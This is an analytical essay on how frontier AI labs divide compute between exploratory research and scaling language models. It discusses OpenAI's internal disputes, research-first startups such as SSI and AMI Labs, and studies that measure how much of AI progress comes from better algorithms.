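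Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that in recent months, researchers who did not work on language models were often denied credits or given too little to validate their research. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected, and one person said OpenAI had closed other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

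Giving a project too little compute can do as much harm as giving it none. A team that doesn't have enough compute for a larger run to follow up a promising small result will have little to show when projects are next ranked, and its project will look like a failure whether or not the idea was good.

Chen rejected this account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still takes most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. He also argued that releasing products improves the science, because researchers get feedback sooner. Noam Brown similarly said that OpenAI's leaders kept funding work on the reasoning model o1 through repeated setbacks.

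The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Chen was talking about foundational research in general, and much of that can be research on language models. The staff's complaints were about research outside language models. Brown's example of o1 is not evidence against those complaints, because o1 was a language model.

Chen gave no figure or definition, so whether his "majority" is true depends on what he includes. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion for serving customers. Everything except serving customers and final training runs comes to 66% of the total. The part that OpenAI itself classed as research, about $2 billion on Epoch AI's assumption, comes to only 29%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training in its accounts, and the proportions may have changed by 2026.

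Chen had reasons to present OpenAI favorably, since it competes for researchers and was valued at $500 billion on the expectation that it would stay ahead. The ten employees had interests too. Some had left, and people tend to remember a company they left as worse than it was. Anyone whose request for compute had failed might blame the system. The newspaper presumably also heard from more unhappy people than contented ones, since contented people seldom contact reporters. But several people made the same specific complaint about credits, and Chen did not deny it in his reply, so research outside language models had probably become hard to fund.

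The departures themselves are weaker evidence. Besides Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, the article names Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham. Vallone, who joined Anthropic, was responsible for protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, and people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had made that job impossible. Cunningham, an economist, suggested that the company's economic research was turning into promotion. Both complaints may be fair, but neither is about exploring new ways to build AI.

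Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher quoted in the article, argues that none of this will hurt the company much because its advantage has moved from research to the habits of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. If Xiao is right, OpenAI could survive a failed research bet more easily than a company whose only advantage is its latest model, but it would also have less need to make such bets.

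### Tworek and Pachocki

Tworek's departure from OpenAI is the clearest case of a senior researcher leaving because he wanted to do exploratory research and could not. He joined in 2019, when OpenAI had about 30 employees, worked on GPT-4 and the first coding models, and ran the team behind its reasoning models. In January 2026 he told colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI" (The Decoder, *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*).

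Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Current language models mostly stop learning when training ends. According to people close to him, Tworek asked for more compute and staff, OpenAI's leadership refused, and the argument ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute told the *Financial Times* that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising.

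As reported, the objection was scientific. Every laboratory has to turn down some of its best people, and it is hard to tell whether a manager rejected an idea because it was bad or because it was unfamiliar. Pachocki may have been right. Tworek had a strong record after o1, but he has also said that scaling reinforcement learning turned out less powerful than he had expected, and that he once thought it would lead straight to artificial general intelligence. An outsider can't settle a disagreement between two experts by comparing their careers, and the details of Tworek's proposal are not public.

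The dispute does show a difference from Bell Labs. Shockley thought Gordon Teal's large crystals were unnecessary, and managers refused Ken Thompson a computer for what became Unix. Both decisions were mistakes, and both men got around them with borrowed time and spare equipment. Researchers at a frontier lab can do this only if the idea works on a few chips, because the people who rank the projects also control the compute for anything larger. Some still try, and Chen said that staff are "very creative" about making backroom deals for chips. When one or two people control the scarce resource, their mistakes are harder for others to correct.

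### Why a large lab might avoid risk

Tworek thinks the problem goes well beyond Pachocki. He believes the large AI companies have become conservative as a group, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave a few days after leaving OpenAI. The Decoder reports that in the interview he attributed this to competition, organization charts and pay.

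He argues that competition forces companies to keep looking strong so they can hold their users and justify what they spend on chips. He says they have all ended up improving the same transformer and selling products that most people can't tell apart. A former employee quoted by the *Financial Times* said much the same, that the race for the best model every quarter forces a company to do what it knows best. This suggests that companies fear one failed trial could ruin them, more than it suggests a winner-take-all contest in which those behind the leader gamble.

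A simpler explanation for the similarity is that the transformer keeps improving. Companies would look equally conservative whether they were all afraid or had all reached the same correct conclusion. Tworek accepts that scaling the transformer has worked and that it can still get better, but he finds entirely new designs more interesting. Whether a lab should fund work on them is a matter of judgement.

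Organizational structure is another plausible cause. Tworek says research that needs several teams is hard to start because each team has a defined job. A project on continual learning, for example, might need changes to pre-training, reinforcement learning and the system that serves customers, and the team responsible for each would have its own targets to meet.

Pay is the least certain of the three. Tworek calls salaries in AI "pretty crazy these days" and says that researchers avoid risky projects because they don't want to lose their jobs. The lemonade-stand experiment supports part of this, because people explored less when poor early results could end their pay. But they were cautious because they could lose future income, and many AI researchers could find another job in a week. Chen says that Meta tried to hire half of his direct reports and that all of them declined, and people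 with offers like that have little to fear from dismissal. Money already earned should also make people bolder. OpenAI reportedly dropped the waiting period before new employees own their shares, and The Decoder's writer suggests that this could encourage risk-taking.

High pay could still discourage exploration in another way that Tworek doesn't mention. If a company pays millions for a researcher because of their work on language models, its managers will want more of it.

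Tworek knows OpenAI well after nearly seven years there, but he knows the other companies mainly from outside. He also needed to restart his career when he gave the interview, and a researcher looking for backers benefits from saying that the big companies have stopped taking risks. That doesn't make him wrong, and he was willing to give up a senior job over this concern.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

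Tworek's remarks about rivals complicate the idea that exploration wins, because he does not describe either Anthropic or Google as overtaking OpenAI by exploring more widely. He admires Anthropic's focus and execution, and thinks it did remarkable things with coding models on less compute and with a smaller team. He attributes Google's success in catching up to its own good decisions and to OpenAI's mistakes and slowness.

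Evidence about how much freedom Anthropic's researchers have is mostly indirect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research there. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR found that the research had sped up over the past year and attributed 80% of the increase to AI itself.

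Tadepalli thinks this is too high, and his reason bears on how a lab divides its compute. He uses a model in which progress depends on two inputs:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI tools make each researcher twice as productive, they will have twice as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will roughly double its compute for experiments. Progress then doubles, but 45% of the gain comes from the added compute, which lowers AI's share from 80% to 44%. The exponents in the equation are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his conclusion does not depend on this equation. It does depend on whether Anthropic expanded its experimental compute in proportion, which outsiders can't check.

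If he is right, disputes like the one at OpenAI will continue despite AI tools. The tools make speculative experiments easy to code, so more people will want to run them and will compete for the same chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) quotes one Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another reportedly said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. A language model wrote the Barlark article from Tadepalli's post, so these quotations are third-hand. They suggest that small experiments are easy to start at Anthropic, but they don't show whether anyone there could get a large compute allocation for an idea that Anthropic's leaders doubted.

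The case for Google DeepMind as a good place for exploratory research is mostly an outsider's guess. The Decoder's writer thinks Tworek would probably fit well there but cites no one who works at the company. Google can fund research from its advertising revenue even in a bad year, somewhat as AT&T did from telephone revenue, which should make a failed project less risky. But all eight inventors of the transformer left Google, although it had that advertising income when they worked there.

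OpenAI and Anthropic now describe the same long-term goal, which is to have AI do AI research. Chen calls it an "automated researcher". The goal is ambitious and its payoff is uncertain, so both companies can fairly be said to still do long-term research. But they add less variety than they would by pursuing different goals, and both are pursuing this one through language models.

No frontier lab appears to publish figures that separate exploratory work from scaling, and competition gives labs a reason not to. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its general conclusions. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor measures such as compute allocation. An evaluator with that access could report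 the share of compute used for projects whose results nobody could forecast at the start, without describing the projects. Labs would have to record their forecasts before each project began, because almost any success looks predictable afterward.

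## Organisations set up to protect exploratory AI research

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to do research that he thought the company would not fund. Some people with the same aim have worked in protected laboratories inside rich companies, some have started companies that put off making a product, and some rely on public money or patient backers.

Bell Labs had a steady income from telephone bills, hard practical problems from the network, and Western Electric's factories to make what it designed. For a new AI method, the equivalent of a factory is a team that can use it to train a full-size model and get that model to users.

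### DeepMind inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind had almost no revenue and wanted to build AI with the full range of human abilities. Google supplied money and computers and let it choose most of its own research for nine years. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. DeepMind reported a small profit the next year, but nearly all its revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet therefore largely decided DeepMind's income, much as AT&T had decided Bell Labs' income.

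DeepMind's main scientific result from those years is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. CASP, a contest that biologists have held every two years since 1994, gives teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public. The organizers compare each prediction with the experimental result:

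score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their true position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure found by experiment.

DeepMind started on the problem in 2016 and won the contest in 2018, with a median score just under 60 on the hardest proteins. Its network used related proteins from many species to estimate the distances between amino acids, since two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch. A separate program then folded the chain to fit those distances.

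The team could have kept refining this design, but it replaced most of it. The second AlphaFold produced the whole shape directly, using a form of the transformer's attention. It also had steps that helped it keep its distances consistent, since for any three amino acids A, B and C,

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own chips, not counting the designs the team tried and dropped.

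Google had no protein business for AlphaFold to serve. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and by 2022 it had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the project, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold shows that a protected laboratory can support four years of uncertain work with no planned product, but it is also the project people remember. DeepMind's hospital app, Streams, was less successful. It passed to Google's health division in 2019, and Google dropped it two years later.

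AlphaFold had steady funding and a very well-defined problem, though the problem came from biologists. It had no equivalent of a factory to turn its predictions into products, so Alphabet had to start another company, Isomorphic Labs, to try to develop drugs from them.

Language models gave DeepMind a possible way to reach users, but the company hardly pursued it. Its researchers had corrected the scaling law by early 2022, yet DeepMind had not released a chatbot to the public when ChatGPT appeared that November. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, so that they could build the Gemini models together. The merger gave DeepMind's researchers a much more direct way to reach Google's users, but it also ended their freedom to mostly ignore what OpenAI was selling. Exploratory work continued, including AlphaFold 3 in 2024, but in an organization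 that was now also in an urgent commercial race.

### FAIR inside Meta

Facebook (now Meta) hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR. AT&T's 1996 split had broken up his group at Bell Labs. FAIR published nearly everything it did. In 2017 it released PyTorch, which became the standard software for building neural networks, including at Meta's competitors. In 2023 it produced the first of Meta's Llama language models.

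A team at FAIR also trained a language model on protein sequences and used it to predict the shapes of more than 600 million proteins. Meta laid the team off in 2023 as it moved toward commercial AI. Some of the team founded the company EvolutionaryScale, whose staff joined Zuckerberg's charity Biohub in 2025.

In 2025, after a disappointing version of Llama, Zuckerberg spent heavily on a new group to build "superintelligence". That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR but none in the new group. LeCun then left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris, as O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*.

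FAIR declined while Meta's advertising revenue was growing, so a lack of money can't explain it. FAIR had a very rich owner, billions of users to supply problems, and product teams that could have adopted its results. But nothing committed Meta to supporting it, so, like any laboratory inside a company, it depended on its owner continuing to value it. AT&T could wait for research because no rival was taking its subscribers. Zuckerberg, however, could see other companies succeeding with language models, which LeCun did not believe would lead to human-level AI.

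### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. The company planned to sell nothing before building its one product, a safe superintelligence. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever, who had already argued that rivals spend much of their money on customers and products, answered that they split the rest among many separate lines of work.

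If SSI spread its $3 billion over five years and spent 60% of it on compute, it would have roughly $360 million a year for compute, against about $5 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If ten main projects took 90% of OpenAI's budget, each got about $450 million, so SSI could spend almost as much on a single idea as OpenAI spent on each of its main projects. But if SSI divided its compute budget among 50 ideas, the number Patel imagined, each would get only about $7 million a year. Sutskever's argument is therefore much stronger for a company that already knows which idea it wants to pursue.

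He seems to think he does. He told Patel that a researcher needs a belief about how AI ought to work, because a correct idea can fail when the experiment has a bug. This is a sensible way to avoid giving up too early, but the same belief could also keep a company working on a bad idea for years.

In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after looking at its secret research, and that SSI's compute would rise about tenfold. Reuters and Bloomberg put the investment at roughly $5 billion, according to *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Apparently SSI had enough compute to convince itself that the idea was worth scaling up, but needed much more to find out how good it was.

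Outsiders can't check whether SSI's research is good, because the company had released no model, product or paper by November 14, 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). Nvidia's investment is some evidence that it is good, but Nvidia also sells the chips SSI will use.

SSI has a lot of money but no income. Sutskever said the answer to how it will make money "will reveal itself", and he expected an AI that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. SSI's current total of about $8 billion would last only eight years if it spent $1 billion a year. The company also has no customers to bring it problems. Sutskever thinks this is mostly an advantage because it keeps SSI out of the "rat race". However, he now puts more weight on releasing AI gradually so that people can see what it does.

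### World models and new materials

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to work on world models. LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". His preferred kind does not try to predict every pixel of a video. One network, E, turns each frame into a short list of numbers, and another, P, predicts the later list from the current one and an action a. Training reduces

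error = ‖P(E(now), a) − E(later)‖²

The network can then leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. It could also reduce the error to zero by giving every frame the same description, so researchers have to add something to the training to prevent this. LeCun's colleagues at FAIR had already built several such models. One from 2025 was trained on more than a million hours of video and then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple arm movements. AMI's investors are now funding the next stage of this research, after Meta paid for the early exploration.

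Periodic Labs is closer to Bell Labs in the source of its research problems. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, launched it in September 2025 with $300 million. They planned to have AI models propose new materials and robots make and test them, starting with a search for better superconductors. Every failed experiment produces data that rivals cannot collect from the web. The founders also said they were helping a chip manufacturer with heat problems in its chips, so at least one of their hard problems came from a customer with a factory. The company still depends on investors for funding.

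### Thinking Machines and the problem of keeping staff

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that July, at a valuation of $12 billion. In January 2026 two of its cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI along with Sam Schoenholz, another early member. At least two more researchers were reportedly leaving.

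Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, suggested several reasons:

- Established companies could pay more in cash, and their shares were easier to sell.
- New companies had trouble getting enough chips, although they had few customers to serve and could use most of what they got for research.
- Some staff were frustrated because they didn't know what the company was going to sell.

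A former OpenAI researcher who knew people there said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The three men are unlikely to have left because they wanted more exploratory research, since they all joined the part of OpenAI that runs its products.

Thinking Machines has since gained both compute and products. In March 2026 it agreed with Nvidia to install at least one gigawatt of new systems, starting in early 2027, and Nvidia invested in the company. Its first model, Inkling, came out in July with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it (Ghaffary, 2026). The company admitted that Inkling was not the strongest model available, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, and recommended it as a base for customization. A second model, Inkling 2 Small, also meant for customers to train further, followed in November (孙, 2026, *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*).

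People kept leaving, however, and by November a third of the team had gone, some of them to Meta, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). That month the company was trying to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion. The departures suggest that a large fundraising round gives a new laboratory much less hold over its researchers than Bell Labs had in the Depression, when hardly anyone else was hiring. They don't settle whether compute was the problem in January, because most of the promised chips have yet to arrive.

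### What investors are buying

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares six research-first companies, or "neolabs", and forecasts when each will first have a frontier model, which mostly means one in the top five on a recognized index. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Discovery Loop's funding figure is newer and comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

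| Company | Main idea | Raised | Forecast power for compute, end of 2028 | Forecast date of first frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed new approach | About $8 billion | 0.29 gigawatts | 2031 (2027 to 2039) |
| Reflection AI | Open-weight language models | About $4.6 billion | 0.12 gigawatts | 2031 (2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | Customizable models | Over $2 billion | 0.9 gigawatts | 2032 (2028 to 2041) |
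| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion | 0.16 gigawatts | 2036 (2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop | Automating research | $1.2 billion | 0.21 gigawatts | 2038 (2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | World models | About $1 billion | 0.03 gigawatts | 2039 (2030 to never) |

FutureSearch's forecaster concludes that people who fund these companies must expect language models to level off, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence first. The forecast's ranges are too wide for the exact dates to mean much, but OpenAI and Anthropic do have substantially more resources. OpenAI's Stargate project, for example, is heading for about ten gigawatts.

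An investor could still make money without believing that language models will level off. A small company can invent something valuable and sell it, or be worth buying for its staff, as Google's $2.7 billion deal with Noam Shazeer's start-up showed. The forecasts are also a poor way to judge exploration, because a company that discovered a better training method and licensed it to Google might never have a top-five model of its own. Bell Labs itself did little with its best field-effect transistor, which was still an important invention.

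The "neolab" label also covers companies that aren't doing much exploratory research. Reflection AI mainly builds familiar kinds of language models, and its first, released in October 2026, scored 30 on an index where the fifth-placed model scored 54. It rents computers for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that price, $4.6 billion would last about two and a half years even with no other expenses. This arrangement is very different from the license contract that paid for Bell Labs.

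Nvidia has backed SSI and Ineffable, and Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that it was expected to supply about half of a planned $5 billion to $6 billion round for Thinking Machines. AT&T paid for research that would make its own network cheaper to run, whereas Nvidia sells to nearly everyone in AI and so gains from any new method that uses a lot of chips, whoever invents it. That makes it a more patient backer than a company that needs to beat other AI developers. But Nvidia has less reason to pay for a method that would let everyone buy far fewer chips, even though such a method might be among the most useful discoveries an exploratory laboratory could make.

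### Public money and patient backers

The Federation of American Scientists memo on "Bell Labs X" proposes about ten laboratories, each receiving $20 million a year from a host company and $100 million from government agencies or charities. The company would also supply practical problems and current technology. After about ten years, the funders would judge each laboratory by its contribution to public science, ignoring any profit to the host, and renew funding for the best seven or eight.

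Ten years is a long time by AI companies' standards, and well over the time the Howard Hughes biologists needed to pull ahead. Judging results afterward also suits exploration better than paying by milestone, as the government plans to do with its X-Labs.

The budget would be tight for an AI laboratory. If it spent a third of its $120 million on compute, it could afford about 18 experiments a year, each using 10²⁴ operations and costing roughly $2.2 million. By Barnett's trend, that should be enough to find and demonstrate new methods in 2028, but not to test them in a frontier model without the host's help. A frontier lab might give that help in return for seeing the results early, or it might decline to host a laboratory whose purpose is to produce science that its competitors can use. The memo is a proposal, mainly for the White House to convene a working group.

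Episteme can be patient for the simpler reason that it has two rich backers, Sam Altman and Masayoshi Son. But its fields, which range from fusion to computational neuroscience, don't serve a common business. Bell Labs could work on chemistry, mathematics and switching in one organisation because one telephone network could use all three.

Answer.AI is a much smaller attempt, which Jeremy Howard and Eric Ries started with $10 million in late 2023. They modelled it more on Thomas Edison's Menlo Park laboratory than on Bell Labs. It is legally a company, but its founders kept enough votes to overrule investors and, according to Gilliam's *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, were in no hurry for revenue. They planned to hire a few generalists to find practical uses for models that other companies had trained.

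Gilliam approves of the choice of Edison, who treated cost and manufacturing as limits from the first experiment. Edison's lab rejected more than 6,000 plant specimens as filaments for a light bulb. It also built a one-third-scale model of its first Manhattan lighting district in the yard, where two weeks of rain ruined the buried cables. Gilliam mainly warns that the laboratory depended on Edison's ideas and attention. He also recommends learning from the early General Electric laboratory, which ran many separate projects at once.

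One of Answer.AI's first results shows what such a group can do with very little compute. A model with 70 billion parameters normally takes 140 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per parameter. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts this to 35 gigabytes, and splitting the model across two gaming cards puts 17.5 gigabytes on each, which fits in a card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Researchers at the University of Washington had worked out how to adjust a model compressed like this, and engineers at Meta had written software for splitting models across chips. In March 2024 Answer.AI and its collaborators got the two to work together. This was useful work with a stated purpose, and it let people who couldn't afford to rent a data center run experiments on large models. The project still depended entirely on large companies for the model.

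### One large laboratory or many

Some people would see these separate companies as an improvement on Bell Labs. Inventors filed more patents, in more categories, after the government broke up AT&T. The transformer's history also supports this view, because Google Brain, DeepMind and Facebook each tried a different design, and a single laboratory might have chosen one of the less successful ones.

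The advantage can be large if the laboratories really do think differently. Suppose managers reject a good new idea half the time. With one laboratory, the idea has a 50% chance of getting a trial. With four that judge independently, the chance that all of them reject it is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

and so the idea gets its trial 94% of the time. But if all four managers trained in the same place and make the same mistakes, the chance goes back to 50%. Many of the new companies' founders come from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Sutskever complained to Patel that there were more companies than ideas, though he also said that competitors who can see each other's work have a reason to try something different.

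AI companies mostly can't see each other's exploratory research. Sutskever would not explain his own idea about how models should learn, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" now. When an experiment fails, colleagues in the same laboratory can avoid repeating it, but ten secretive companies may each run the same failed experiment. The Bell Labs X plan would avoid some of this waste by rewarding laboratories for public science, and FAIR avoided it for years by publishing.

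Dividing the money too finely is another risk. A billion dollars a year gives ten laboratories $100 million each, enough for dozens of serious experiments. Split among a thousand laboratories, it gives each $1 million, too little for one experiment of 10²⁴ operations. The evidence supports having several well-funded laboratories rather than either extreme, but it doesn't establish an exact number, which depends on the cost of a convincing test.

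Google may have found a compromise by backing exploratory research outside the company. David Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable, and Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left to start Discovery Loop. Google has invested in both and supplies them with computing. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) also lists Google's parent, Alphabet, among SSI's backers. If one of these companies finds a better method, Google will own part of it, and none of Google's managers will have had to approve the research.

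## Measurements of what drives AI progress and whether research has narrowed

Investors in research-first companies are betting that better ideas will matter more than bigger computers. Past progress is a partial test of that bet, because two equally capable models may have taken very different amounts of compute to train. Counts of published papers can also show, though less reliably, whether researchers are trying fewer kinds of ideas.

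### Separating better methods from more compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year, a result that takes 600 units today will take 100 in a year and about 17 in two years. A company that still uses 600 units next year will get a model that would have taken 3,600 units with today's methods.

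Added compute multiplies this gain. If the company also raises its budget fivefold, to 3,000 units, it gets the equivalent of 18,000 of today's units, or 30 times what it started with. Analysts divide the credit by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

ln 6 / ln 30 = 1.79 / 3.40 = 53%

Better methods get 53% of the credit here, and compute gets the rest.

Companies change their methods and their budgets together, so outsiders see only the combined result and have to estimate what the extra compute would have achieved alone. The remaining improvement is called "algorithmic", a loose term that covers new network designs, better training data, better-tuned settings and anything else besides more computation.

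### The sixfold estimate

The best-known recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and two researchers at Google DeepMind, which paid for it. They needed a measure of capability that works across several years, and single benchmarks don't provide one. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. They therefore combined 38 benchmarks by assuming that each model has one capability number, C, and each benchmark one difficulty number, D:

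score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability from there. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both.

They next related capability to F, the number of operations in training:

C = k ln F + b

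Here k is what extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one company had built with the same recipe, which holds b still. Only three families had enough data, all of them Llama models from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

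exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so a little over half of the improvement came from better recipes and the rest from added compute.

The sixfold figure is uncertain and depends on which models are measured. The first two Llama families give rates of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. If they follow the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to ninefold. Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the study gives the sixfold figure without the range.

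### Why catching up looks faster

Estimates are much higher for models that match a capability somebody else has already reached. One analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each of a series of levels on a capability index. The required compute fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average.

Critics objected that the results for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests an unreliable method. They also suspected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, made later ones look too efficient. When the analyst removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The analyst expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200, and a leading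 critic's forecast for one level worked out at about 13-fold.

A lab that is catching up has advantages that don't come from better methods at the frontier. It knows the goal is reachable, and it can train on a stronger model's answers, as DeepSeek did when it improved a small model with R1's written solutions. Later models also tend to use more computation while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out, and some companies tune their models to the benchmarks. Catch-up rates help predict how fast a capability will spread, but the lower estimate, which excludes models trained on a stronger model's output, is a better guide to how fast the leaders' own methods improve.

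### Removing one innovation at a time

These rates don't identify which ideas produced the gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to find out by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. An earlier study by Ho had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

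The researchers tested the way the network represents word order, the function each unit applies to its inputs, the program that adjusts the parameters, and a few other components. Nearly all saved less than a factor of two. The savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicts a total saving of 21.7 times compared with the older design, but all the changes together saved only 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for things the researchers couldn't test, such as better data, the total stayed below 100 times.

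Much of the missing improvement depended on model size. The group trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the main recurrent design before 2017) at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The trend implies a reduction of about 77 times at the amounts of compute researchers had in 2017.

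The pattern makes sense if the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose error falls as C^−α for the LSTM and C^−β for the transformer, ignoring the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. A transformer trained with compute C then matches an LSTM trained with g times as much, where

g ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

In a hypothetical case where β exceeded α by 0.25, g would grow as C^0.25, and each ten-thousandfold increase in compute would make the transformer's advantage ten times larger.

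Extending the measured trends to a 2023 budget of about 10²² operations gives this breakdown:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| 2022 correction to the scaling law | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the improvement, and one of them corrected an earlier mistake.

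The study extrapolates from tiny models to ones that took roughly 100,000 times as much compute to train. The two changes would still account for most of the total if the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured, but the 352 could change a lot. Few people studied how to scale LSTMs well, so the older design may look worse than it would have with more study. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Critics add that the experiments left out most of what distinguishes recent models such as DeepSeek-V3, including its many small "expert" subnetworks and its compressed form of attention. The study stops at 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning.

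With those reservations, this is a good argument for exploratory research. One design, from eight people at Google, seems to have contributed more than all the later refinements that were tested combined.

### How exploration and scaling depend on each other

The transformer's gains are also a good argument for scaling. At the smallest sizes its advantage was a factor of eight or so, which is useful but wouldn't have changed an industry. The advantage reached the hundreds only because companies kept spending more. They would have got little of the benefit if they had stopped scaling after the transformer was invented, and would have wasted most of their money if they had scaled only LSTMs.

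This dependence on scale also makes good ideas hard to recognize. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of four in a run of 10²⁵. At the prices Denain and Wu used, the small run costs about $220 and the large one about $22 million. A researcher who saw a 10% saving in the $220 experiment could reasonably drop the idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may even do harm at small scales and help at large ones. A laboratory without much compute would then have evidence against a method that works at large scale.

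Researchers can reduce this problem by testing an idea at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows. The MIT group found the transformer's steeper curve this way. These tests take much less compute than one full-size run, but a slope measured over a short range can mislead. The first version of the scaling law, for example, overestimated how big companies should make their models. These results support Patel's side of his disagreement with Sutskever over how much compute a new idea needs, at least for ideas whose benefits grow with scale.

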